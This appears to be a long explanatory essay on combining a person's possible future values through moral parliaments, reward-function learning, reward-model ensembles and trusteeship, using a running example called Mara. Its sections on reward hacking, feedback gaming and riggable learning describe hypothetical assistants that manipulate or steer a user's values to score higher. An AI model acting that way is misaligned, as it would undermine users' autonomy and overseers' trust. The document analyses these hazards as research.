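Mara might refuse to let a random draw decide whether she marries or enters a convent. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about such draws. They consider a person who is 10 per cent confident that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. One of the three finds it plausible that she should push him with a 10 per cent probability, and another finds this wildly unattractive. They suggest letting the delegates bargain as if the lottery were real, then choosing the option to which the agreed lottery gives the highest probability.

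In Mara's original bargain, this selects home and family, which had a 79 per cent chance. But the religious delegates agreed only in return for a 20 per cent chance that she would join the order. If Mara never gives them that chance, they score 0.2, compared with 0.3 in her present life. This may not matter on the evidence reading, because she owes the delegates nothing and wants only a good estimate of what is best, but on the claims reading she has broken the bargain.

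If Mara rules out lotteries from the start, the groups can't reach a bargain over the four original options. Relief work, home and family, and the order each leave at least one group worse off than her present life does, so she would stay where she is. Adding the retreat helps here too, because home and family with the retreat is better for every group than her present life. Before considering a lottery, she should therefore look for more packages like this, perhaps by asking each group what would make its least objectionable alternative acceptable.

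### Parliaments in practice

Some organisations already divide resources in a similar way. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which splits its money among several moral and factual outlooks under a policy of "worldview diversification". But a budget is much easier to divide than a life, so this is little evidence of how a parliament would handle Mara's choice.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler describe a design for an "Automated Parliament" in which AI models serve as delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The delegates propose motions and vote on them, so each has a reason to propose ones the others can accept. A delegate for utilitarianism can draw on a large published literature, but a delegate for one of Mara's future selves would need an accurate forecast of her values, which is much harder to obtain.

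Researchers could test such a parliament by repeating the same negotiation many times in different speaking orders. If the retreat emerged only when the religious delegate spoke first, Mara would learn more about the procedure than about her values. They could also give the delegates fixed scores, such as those in her example, and compare the delegates' agreement with the Nash bargain. This would show whether the delegates could find packages that help every group, but not whether those packages would be good for Mara.

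### Between people and within one person

Nobody has found a parliament that settles conflicts between people to everyone's satisfaction, which may be a reason to doubt that one could settle conflicts within a single person. Newberry and Ord accept much of this objection. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and a complete account of the ideal moral parliament might be as hard to find as a complete account of ideal government.

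Some political difficulties disappear inside one person. Mara's delegates don't have to raise taxes, enforce contracts or stop the losing side from starting a civil war. They remember the same childhood, and she can set their rules and limit what they know in ways that would be impossible or wrong with citizens. This makes an agreement easier to reach and carry out, but it isn't necessarily the right one.

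The comparison with politics is also imperfect because most of Mara's branch selves will never have to live with her decision. When two neighbours compromise over a fence, both have to live beside it, and each can complain if the other decides alone. If Mara treats her branch selves only as evidence, she should use the parliament mainly to find options she had overlooked, such as the retreat, and judge those options by how likely they are to be good for her.

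## Keeping a probability distribution over reward functions

An assistant could treat the three groups' values as rival hypotheses about what Mara values, instead of combining them into one decision as averaging, voting and a parliament do. Researchers in artificial intelligence state such a hypothesis as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to maximize. The three candidates for Mara are the service, home and religious scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The assistant starts with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the groups' shares of the hundred branches, and revises them based on what she does and says.

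The usual way to revise the probabilities is Bayes' rule. The assistant multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of the new observation if that candidate were right, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose Mara gives up a free weekend to help at a food bank. The assistant thinks this had a 60 per cent chance if she has service values and a 30 per cent chance under either of the other candidates. The products are 0.24, 0.105 and 0.075, so the new probabilities are 57, 25 and 18 per cent. Home and family still has the highest expected score, at 0.63 against 0.57 for relief work. After a second such weekend, the probability of service values rises to 73 per cent, and relief work has the higher expected score, at 0.73 against 0.62.

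### The value of finding out

If Mara has to choose today without learning anything more, keeping the candidates separate makes no difference to an assistant that maximises her expected score. Home and family gets 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.64, which is the weighted average again. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that maximising expected reward under a distribution over reward functions is the same as planning with their mean.

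The probabilities become useful when she can learn something before she chooses. If the assistant could find out which group's values were hers, it would recommend whichever of relief work, home or the order fit those values. That recommendation would score 1, so her expected score would rise from 0.64 to 1.00. This gain of 0.36 is the *value of information*, the most she could gain from finding out, before subtracting the time, money or effort it takes.

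Partial information is worth less than full information. Suppose a test reveals only whether Mara has religious values. There is a 25 per cent chance that she does, in which case she enters the order and scores 1. If she doesn't, the odds between service and home are 40 to 35, and her best choice is home and family, with an expected score of 0.787. Her overall expected score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.787 = 0.84.

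| What Mara finds out before choosing | Expected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0 |
| Whether she has home values | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Whether she has service values | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Whether she has religious values | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Which of the three she has | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The test for religious values is worth the most of the three single tests, although those values are the least probable. Without it Mara would go home, which scores only 0.2 if her values are religious. The test for home values is worth the least because a negative result, which has a 65 per cent chance, leaves her unsure which of the other two sets of values she has. She would then switch to relief work, which scores 0 if her values are religious.

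Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a month in the order's guest house would move 80 per cent of women with religious values and 20 per cent of women without them. Mara would enter the order if it moved her and go home if it didn't, for an expected score of 0.70. If the figures were 60 and 40 per cent, she should go home whatever happened in the guest house, so the month would be worth nothing as a test. The month might also make her religious when she wasn't before, which would make it a poor test of the values she arrived with.

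### Rules for a cautious assistant

The assistant's advice also depends on whether it considers more than the average score. Under a *worst-case* rule, it recommends the option whose lowest score under any candidate is highest. Under a *minimax regret* rule, it compares each option with the best available one under each candidate and recommends the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Option | Expected score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
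|---|---|---|---|
| A: relief work | 0.40 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B: home and family | **0.64** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C: contemplative order | 0.355 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D: present life | 0.41 | **0.3** | **0.7** |

Both rules select Mara's present life. They agree here because every group's best option scores 1, so an option's regret is 1 minus its score. On the raw scores, the rules disagree. Home and family has the best worst case, since no group scores it below 6, but the order has the smallest maximum regret, at 10 points. So an assistant that uses either rule still has to decide how to compare the groups' scales.

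Both rules ignore the probabilities except for whether they are zero. If only one branch in a hundred were religious, both rules would still keep Mara in her present life because of that branch, and without it they would send her home. The religious group had similar power under a unanimity rule, and that power is no easier to justify when the group is only a hypothesis.

### Inverse reward design

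Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed their method for a designer whose reward function leaves something out. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt and grass, where it works well. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about, and may drive straight through it if it follows her function literally.

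Their idea was to treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she meant. They assume that

P(stated function | true function) is proportional to exp(*β* × *V*),

where *V* is how well the stated function's behaviour does in the *training* environment, as judged by the true function, and *β* is higher for a more skilful designer. A function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps as one that ignores it. Both therefore remain plausible, and the robot has learned nothing about lava from her silence.

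Mara's statements need the same treatment. Suppose that at twenty-nine, while choosing between two office jobs, she told a friend she wanted a higher salary. She might have wanted to give the money away, save for a house or clear her debts before entering the order. An assistant that took the remark literally could rule out the convent, even though she was only comparing office jobs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often robots entered lava cells in a grid. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the new maps were 5 per cent lava. One kind of robot followed the designer's reward function literally. The other sampled possible true reward functions and planned for the worst of them. The second kind entered lava less often, even in a harder version where it had no lava detector and saw only 50 numerical features of each cell. All the methods did worse when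 a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, since it could easily mistake some lava for a target.

The cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold, so they expected that asking the designer further questions would be important. For Mara, those questions are the tests described above.

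Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that worst-case planning needs a reference point. Suppose the assistant measures every option as a gain or loss compared with Mara's present life, which then scores 0 under every candidate. Each alternative is a loss under at least one candidate (home and family loses 0.1 under the religious scores), so her present life has the best worst case. But if the assistant measures from home and family instead, every other option is a loss under at least one candidate, and the assistant will favour going home. Since no option beats another in all three groups, the assistant will choose whichever life it measures from. In the robot experiments, the best reference point was the average behaviour on the training maps, though the researchers thought the right choice would depend on the situation.

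### Ensembles of reward models

Developers face a related problem when they train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. The chatbot may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One common defence is to use an *ensemble* of reward models, each trained from a different random starting point or on different data.

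A developer can use an ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or its average minus some multiple of the variance, which measures how much the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

effective reward = −*β* × log E[exp(−*r*/*β*)],

where *r* is the reward, E is the average over the candidate reward functions and *β* now sets the degree of caution. As *β* grows, the result approaches the average. As it shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the lowest score. For Mara, the formula recommends home and family until *β* falls below about 0.15 and her present life after that.

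If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2*β*. Otherwise this is an approximation and can be too pessimistic. With *β* at 0.1, for example, it values home and family at 0.17, which is lower than even the religious group's score of 0.2. The variance is also hard to estimate, and Hahami and colleagues calculate a typical error of about 71 per cent with five models. Their paper is theoretical and assumes that the stated uncertainty is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

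*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the accuracy and calibration of common ways to estimate this uncertainty, including ensembles. The underlying model's size and initialization had the most meaningful effect, and most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. If the same is true of Mara's simulation, improving the simulator would help her more than refining the formula for caution.

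Other recent methods build the uncertainty into training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) does so with ensembles or prompts to a language model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when the models disagree and also when simulated human raters disagree. Mara's assistant could similarly distinguish between conflicting forecasts of her values and cases where Mara contradicts herself.

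More caution isn't always safer, however. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that cautious training, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour, can increase reward hacking later on in reasoning models, when they produce answers unlike those the reward models have seen. Developers have assumed that such training makes a model behave more safely as it continues to adapt.

Ensembles are also vulnerable to errors that their members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that if *J* equally accurate judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

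*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth slightly less than 2. Their disagreement gives no warning of this, because it measures only the errors they don't share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can tell these cases apart from the scores alone, without an outside check or further assumptions.

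The risk grows with the number of options the assistant searches through. Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how much varying errors inflate the winning option's score grows with √(log *K*), where *K* is the number of options. If the assistant invents a thousand packages for Mara and picks the highest-scoring one, the bound is more than twice as high as if it chose among her original four. Creative searching, which helped the parliament find the retreat, is therefore riskier when the assistant's estimates are unreliable.

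### When the assistant can change what it is learning

So far the assistant has only observed Mara. But it could also introduce her to people, choose what she reads and suggest how she spends her weekends, which may all affect what she values. Suppose it steers her towards valuing home and family, then recommends a life built around them. By her new values, the result scores 1.00, the same as if the assistant had found out what she wanted.

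Steering can even score higher than honest learning. Suppose the order accepts only half the women who apply, and a refused applicant keeps her present life. If Mara has religious values, her expected score from applying is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Honest learning is now worth 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.91, while steering her towards home still scores 1.00. The assistant therefore has a reason to make sure she never becomes religious. Steering gets this higher score by changing her values, without learning anything about them. Home and family is still worth 0.64 on average by the values she would otherwise have had.

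The assistant might not even have to change Mara's values if it could get her to give misleading answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) calls this "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects on a person's preferences. Gaming may be easier to detect, because what Mara does afterwards can contradict what she said, whereas her words and actions will agree if the assistant has changed her values.

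### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal test for this hazard. Let *h* be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. After *h*, the agent has an expected reward function *e*(*h*), which is the sum of P(*R* | *h*) × *R* over all the candidate reward functions *R*. Learning is *unriggable* if, from every point in the process, the sum over all complete histories of

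P(*h* | *π*) × *e*(*h*)

is the same for every plan *π* the agent could follow. The agent can expect to learn something, but it can't expect its plan to push the answer in any particular direction.

At the start, Mara's expected reward function is 0.40 × *service* + 0.35 × *home* + 0.25 × *religion*. A perfect test would leave the assistant certain of one candidate, but the average over the possible results would still be this mixture. The guest-house test also preserves the average. It has an 80 per cent chance of moving Mara if her values are religious and a 20 per cent chance if they are not. Overall, it has a 35 per cent chance of moving her, which would raise the probability of religious values to 57 per cent, and a 65 per cent chance of not moving her, which would lower it to 8 per cent. The average is still 25 per cent. A plan to steer Mara towards home changes the average, because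 the expected result is *home* alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter condition than unriggability. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favor, learning is uninfluenceable because either parent would give the same answer. If the mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor, learning is riggable because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, learning is unriggable because the child can't make "banker"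 more likely by choosing whom to ask. It is still influenceable, since the parents may disagree and the answer then depends on which one the child asks.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

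Mara's assistant could do something similar. It might arrange in advance for a persuasive nun to write to her if the order has a place, and for nobody to mention religion if it doesn't, while keeping the overall chance of religious values at 25 per cent. If she developed these values only when she could act on them, learning that looks honest would again score 1.00. The test for predictable movement would not detect this, because the assistant would have changed the circumstances in which she became religious without changing the overall probability.

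Riggable learning can also produce choices that are worse according to every candidate reward function. Suppose asking the mother costs the child 1 point whichever career is right. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from medicine. Asking the father would have avoided the cost under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising its expected learned reward never makes such a sacrifice if its learning is unriggable.

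They tested the career example in a small grid where the agent can walk to a parent, to money or to a stethoscope, and loses 0.1 reward with each step. One agent could influence its own learning. The other used a *counterfactual* rule, under which the correct career is the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her, whether or not it actually goes.

| What the parents would say | What the influenceable agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
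|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The agent that avoids asking is the most worrying, because it stays uncertain on purpose. Until it asks, it counts half the banker's reward. An assistant might likewise avoid a conversation that would settle what Mara wants, if it could score better while it remained uncertain.

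The counterfactual agent does better partly because Armstrong and colleagues defined the mother's answer as correct. For Mara, the equivalent might be the values she would have developed if nobody had switched the assistant on. The assistant can't change those values, but it may struggle to estimate them. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So someone would have to settle a great deal in advance.

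### Which of Mara's values should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an assistant should aim for when its actions change the person it serves. In their model, the person's current reward function is part of the situation, and it can change after each action. They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which reward function they use to evaluate outcomes.

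| Objective | Values that judge Mara's life | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she holds now | Can lock them in, or still change her |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the assistant | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and may still change her |
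| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at each moment, if the assistant leaves their development unaltered | May leave the assistant little to do |
| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, looking one step ahead | Can miss later harm, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to hold | May allow only inaction |

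Maximising real-time reward can lead an assistant to change a person's values, even though it looks humane because it tries to please each Mara while she exists. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. Over three or more steps, an assistant that maximises real-time reward will convert him.

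They prove that under fairly weak conditions, this objective always favours influence if the assistant plans far enough ahead. Suppose steering Mara towards home would make her miserable for two years, scoring 0, and then give her a score of 1 every year. Honest learning gives her an average of 0.91 a year from the start. Steering has the higher total after about 23 years, and over forty years it scores 38 points to honest learning's 36.5. Planning for a shorter period would remove this incentive, but the assistant could then miss other harms. Clickbait, for example, attracts readers now and loses their trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

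Using only Mara's present values doesn't reliably protect them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this destroys the ambition and makes him unhappy.

In their own proposal, ParetoUD, the "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability". It permits a plan only if the plan scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. It then rules out any permitted plan if another permitted plan scores better under one reward function and no worse under the rest. For Mara, this works much like unanimity. None of her original alternatives passes, but home and family with the annual retreat does, because all three groups prefer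 it to her present life.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that this rule would probably recommend inaction in many real cases. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, and would let an assistant pursue a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. Among other conditions, her layers of preference should not conflict too much, and she should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it.

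The requirement to endorse the past offers little protection against steering, because if Mara is successfully steered towards home, she will probably be glad of it. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and most of the protection has to come from those limits. But someone has to define manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a formula could do it. If they keep the numbers in Bob's case and change only the story, the same influence can seem desirable. An assistant that introduced Mara to her first good friend might change her values as predictably as one that isolated her from her old friends.

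### Is there a true reward function to find?

These methods are described as learning, which suggests that Mara already has a true reward function for the assistant to discover. That fits the view that the branches are evidence about her values. If the branches instead determine her values, 40 per cent is only the share of branches that end in service. The assistant can still calculate 0.64 for home and family, but it can't expect 1.00 from finding out which candidate is true, because none of them is.

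The simulation makes this objection harder to dismiss. All hundred branches started from the same Mara at thirty, so nothing about her then explains why forty ended in service and twenty-five in religion. When the assistant sees her at the food bank, it may be learning that she has cared most about service all along, or that the accidents of the past few months have started her on a path towards it. In the second case its probabilities are forecasts of her future values, and it could forecast those perfectly without discovering which future would be best for her.

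Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption, that the assistant knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change the person's reward function. The assistant still can't determine which of those functions should count, so more data about Mara wouldn't remove the difficulty.

If Mara's values have already begun to settle, the assistant's probabilities may still help her notice this before she commits to a life she will regret. But she should read a probability of 73 per cent for service as a prediction about herself, and ask how much the assistant contributed to it. Her answers may also vary from week to week even if her values haven't changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses this problem in human feedback and suggests using data collected over time to see whether preferences really change.

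### Signs that the learning has gone wrong

Before agreeing to a plan, Mara can check for riggable learning by asking the assistant what probabilities it expects to have afterwards, averaged over all possible outcomes. If it now gives home values a probability of 35 per cent but expects a summer of family parties to raise this to 60, the plan is likely to change her, or at least her answers. She might still accept it, as people accept education or therapy, but she should not count the result as a discovery. As the example of the persuasive nun showed, an unchanged average doesn't prove that the assistant isn't influencing her, so she should also ask whether it has arranged for particular values to appear only when they are convenient.

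A different failure occurs when the right values are missing from the list. Suppose Mara cares most about music, which none of the three candidates includes, and spends her evenings practising at home. The assistant observes only that she stays in. It puts the chance of this on any evening at 50 per cent if she has home values, 30 per cent if she has religious values and 10 per cent if she has service values. After three evenings at home, it gives home values a probability of 86 per cent. More evenings at home raise that figure further, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the three candidates, however badly they fit.

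Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit. It can't be expected to work well unless the starting probabilities give some weight to the true reward function or a close approximation. Checking whether the candidate functions disagree won't reveal the problem, because they may all share the same error, as Afrin and Shihab point out about judges.

A better check is whether the leading candidate predicts Mara's behavior well, regardless of how it compares with the others. Suppose she stays in on nineteen evenings out of twenty. That is four standard deviations above the ten or so that home values predicted. The assistant should then doubt its list of candidates, even though it is almost certain of home values. It could reserve some probability for "none of these" from the start, but it would have to ask her what she does all evening to learn how that unknown candidate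 scored her four options.

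## Returning the choice to the present self

With averaging, voting, bargaining or learning a reward function, someone else works out the answer for Mara. She could instead look at the branches herself, talk to some of the women in them, and decide whose judgement to trust.

### Choosing a trustee

Horne considered giving each ideal self a vote but prefers to leave the choice with the actual person. His main objection to voting would remain even if social choice theorists found a perfect rule. Basing a person's reasons on her desires was appealing partly because she could usually find out what those reasons were and would be motivated by them. A vote among ideal selves makes both less likely. Nobody could count the votes when making a choice, so most people would never learn what they had reason to do. Someone who did learn the result might not care about it, and that wouldn't make her irrational.

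Suppose Mara learns from a letter that home and family has beaten her present life by 210 Borda points to 160. The home group voted for it out of love for children and a particular town. The service group put it second, perhaps because a settled woman can still volunteer. The religious group put it third, only because they thought relief work would be worse. No single reason supports the total, and some of the reasons may contradict one another. Mara could accept every step of the count and still not want to go home.

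Horne finds this troubling but not decisive, since a person's reasons may be hard to know and act on. The problem is also less serious on the evidence reading. People take medicines because of trials whose statistics they can't follow, and Mara could trust a good estimate of her values in the same way. On the claims reading, the result is supposed to express what she cares about, so her indifference to it is harder to dismiss.

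Under Horne's alternative, the *trusteeship solution*, a person imagines surveying all her ideal selves and choosing which of them to become. She should then do what that self would want her to do. The name comes from theories of political representation, in which a delegate carries out the voters' instructions while a trustee uses her own judgement about what is good for them. If Mara made the nun her trustee, the nun's outlook would guide her decisions about money, friends and her parents as well as the convent. Because Mara would be choosing among whole outlooks, she could end up with a different option from the one that looked most attractive by itself.

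People already do something like this when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they wouldn't like who they would have to become to succeed in it.

Horne argues that Mara can make a mistake by switching trustees, even though she may choose any of them. Suppose she trusts the mother and moves home, then two years later begins to live as the relief worker would advise. Horne says the relief worker she met at thirty is no longer one of her ideal selves. At thirty-two, Mara has a mortgage and promises to keep, and any ideal self who starts from there will count breaking them as a reason against leaving. If such a self would still tell her to leave, she makes no mistake by going.

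### Why let the least informed woman choose?

It seems odd to give the actual person the final say, since better informed selves were consulted because she is ignorant and inconsistent. Horne answers that the ideal selves have already had their errors removed. The remaining choice is among outlooks that are all rationally permissible, and he sees no reason why her actual preferences shouldn't settle it. He also doesn't expect everyone to choose the ideal self most like their current one. Greenie, his environmentalist, might feel that the eco-terrorist self is what she had been looking for all along.

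That answer works less well for Mara. Her branch selves are ordinary women at the end of simulated lives, and some may be addicted, deluded or badly informed. Nobody has removed their errors, so she would have to check for them before treating the candidates as equally good. They may know a great deal, but she knows little about them, and might choose the mother only because the mother is better company. On the evidence reading, this would be like believing a witness because she is charming. On the claims reading it is less worrying, because liking the kind of person she would become may be a good reason to choose her.

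Horne also accepts that his solution works only if the actual person would respond in a definite way to the selves presented to them. The operators could test this by making a hundred copies of Mara at thirty, introducing each to the same mother, nun and relief worker in varying order, and asking whom she trusted. If ninety-five chose the mother, trusteeship would give a fairly clear answer. But if forty-five chose the mother, thirty the relief worker and twenty-five the nun, Mara's choice would depend on chance details of the meeting. The operators would then need a rule for combining a hundred conflicting choices of trustee.

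### No neutral standard for choosing a rule

Trusteeship at least tries to avoid choosing a combining rule. That choice is harder to justify than it may seem, because anyone who claims that one rule is right for Mara needs a standard for judging rules.

Facts about the world probably can't settle whether a small group of branches deserves protection from a large one. They can show Mara that she is wrong about how much home leave relief workers get, but someone who knew every fact would still have to make that value judgement. Mara might also be unable to follow such a person's advice. Their mind would be so much larger than hers that the future they preferred might contain nothing she recognised as good, and she couldn't tell whether they had discovered something or gone mad.

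She could appeal to her own attitudes towards the rules, but these may conflict. She may believe that every branch self should have an equal say and also that the nuns should have a greater say because they care more. She can't resolve this by applying her favourite rule, because she is trying to decide which rule to favour. Even if she had a clear favourite, it isn't obvious that a preference about procedures should override all her other preferences. If the rule required her to abandon her disabled brother, she might sensibly give up the rule.

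The remaining possibility is to use the rule Mara would endorse after ideal reflection. But people disagree about what ideal reflection involves, for much the same reasons they disagree about rules. Requiring a rule to pass its own test doesn't help either. Suppose the branch selves choose among four rules, and each self cares only about the life a rule would give Mara.

| Rule used to choose | Life it gives Mara | Rule it selects from the four |
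|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A: relief work | Plurality, with 40 first places |
| Pairwise majority | B: home and family | Pairwise majority, which beats each of the others |
| Average of raw scores | C: contemplative order | Average of raw scores, at 26.05 |
| Unanimity for any change | D: present life | Unanimity, because some group opposes every replacement |

Each rule selects itself, so passing this test doesn't help identify the best one. Further checking has no natural stopping point. If Mara lets ten copies of herself think about the rules for a thousand years, she can still ask why she didn't use a hundred, or have another group check their conclusions.

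The regress would matter less if most reasonable standards led to the same life, because then she wouldn't have to choose among them. People who can't agree on a voting rule may still agree to reject one that would make everyone worse off. But such agreement may not settle her decision.

### Advisers and authorities

Mara could give up the search for a rule or a self with final authority over her. She would then treat a branch self's values as a fact about what she would come to value under certain conditions, and she would have to decide how to respond. Even if all hundred branch selves had grown cruel and recommended cruelty, she could refuse. She could also trust some more than others. She might usually follow a forty-year-old whose reasons she understood, but be more cautious with a ninety-year-old whose concerns made no sense to her.

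Treating the branch selves as advisers doesn't stop the regress. If Mara follows the mother's advice, she can still ask whether she chose well, or whether another week of thought would have changed her mind. She ends the questioning by making a decision.

But someone has to make a choice that no theory settles sooner or later. Suppose Mara became fully informed and held the theory that she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. She would already be that person, so the theory would give her no guidance and she would simply have to choose. Adopting the Borda count is also a decision that stops the regress, although the arithmetic that follows makes this easy to overlook. Choosing directly is therefore no more arbitrary than choosing a rule. A rule does have one practical advantage, since Mara can commit to it before she knows the result. If she chooses directly, she may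 talk herself into whatever she wanted at the start.

In Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes hard choices as those in which no option is better overall but each leads to a very different life. She calls such options "on a par". More information won't settle the choice, but a person can commit herself to one option and so help to make herself a certain kind of person. If Mara committed herself to family life, she would have a new reason to continue with it, whereas after a coin toss she might be just as willing to toss again. Chang adds that people who aren't ready to commit may rationally wait.

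Mara can also defer to her branch selves on only some questions. Reflection matters to her in proportion to the chance that it will change her mind, so she has much to gain from it where she is unsure, as she is about her work. She is certain that she should look after her brother, so she could keep that commitment fixed and take advice on everything else. However, this approach would protect any conviction she was certain of, whether it was sound or a prejudice.

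### An experiment with simulated future selves

If Mara is to choose among advisers, it matters how people respond to meeting such advisers. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues studied this in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) with 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28. Each participant described a real decision for the coming year and two options, labelled A and B. The most common decisions were about education, careers and moving.

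The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way. The others talked to one or more avatars of themselves thirty years older. Each avatar had an artificially aged face and a copy of the participant's voice, and a language model generated its side of the conversation. One group met only a self who had chosen option A, another met only a self who had chosen option B, and a third group met both. The last group met both and a self who had chosen a third option that the system invented. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a self who had become a professor of bioengineering if she had said she loved teaching. Everyone who met avatars talked with them for at least seven minutes.

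| Change after the session | Avatar group | Control group | Reported *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to A after meeting only A's future self | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Moved to B after meeting only B's future self | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| Moved to A or B after meeting both future selves | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| Chose a third option after meeting all three | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the avatars had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. In their abstract, Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the effect of meeting a single avatar significant, but neither *p*-value for it meets that threshold. Even these values may overstate the evidence. If the percentages refer to whole groups, 7 of 38 people moved to A compared with 3 of 37 in the control group, and the same statistical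 test gives a *p*-value of about 0.17. They also report the control group's movement to B as 5.3 per cent in one place and 2.7 per cent in another. The study is only weak evidence that one-sided presentation is persuasive, though it may well be.

The other two results are stronger. Their reported *p*-values count only differences in the expected direction, but counting both directions raises them to just 0.026 and 0.030. Meeting both selves seems to have made people more likely to change their minds, which could mean that they deliberated better or that they were more confused.

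The result for the third option is the most striking but hard to interpret. Eight of the forty people who met a third avatar chose its option, but the control group had no specific third option to consider. According to Science News, the researchers only asked whether they would choose a path they hadn't previously considered. The difference could therefore come from hearing a good suggestion, with the aged face and familiar voice adding little. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist quoted in the article, points out that companies can use novelty to attract customers to worse products. He would also have liked the control group to talk to another person, as people facing hard decisions usually do.

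The researchers designed every avatar to describe a life that had turned out well, partly because imagining bad futures can cause distress. Participants therefore compared the best realistic version of each option. They rated the avatars' reasoning about how life had gone and the avatars' sense of meaning above emotional warmth and realistic appearance. This fits Horne's view that people want reasons they can understand, though it doesn't show that the reasons changed anyone's mind.

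The study measured people's intentions immediately after the session, but not what they later did or whether they were glad of it. Those who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through than those who didn't. The avatar groups did not improve significantly more than the control group in how conflicted they felt, how much control they felt they had, or how connected they felt to their future selves. No one checked whether the avatars' forecasts were accurate. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, told Science News that it remains to be seen whether people will stick with their new choices.

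### Choosing whom Mara meets

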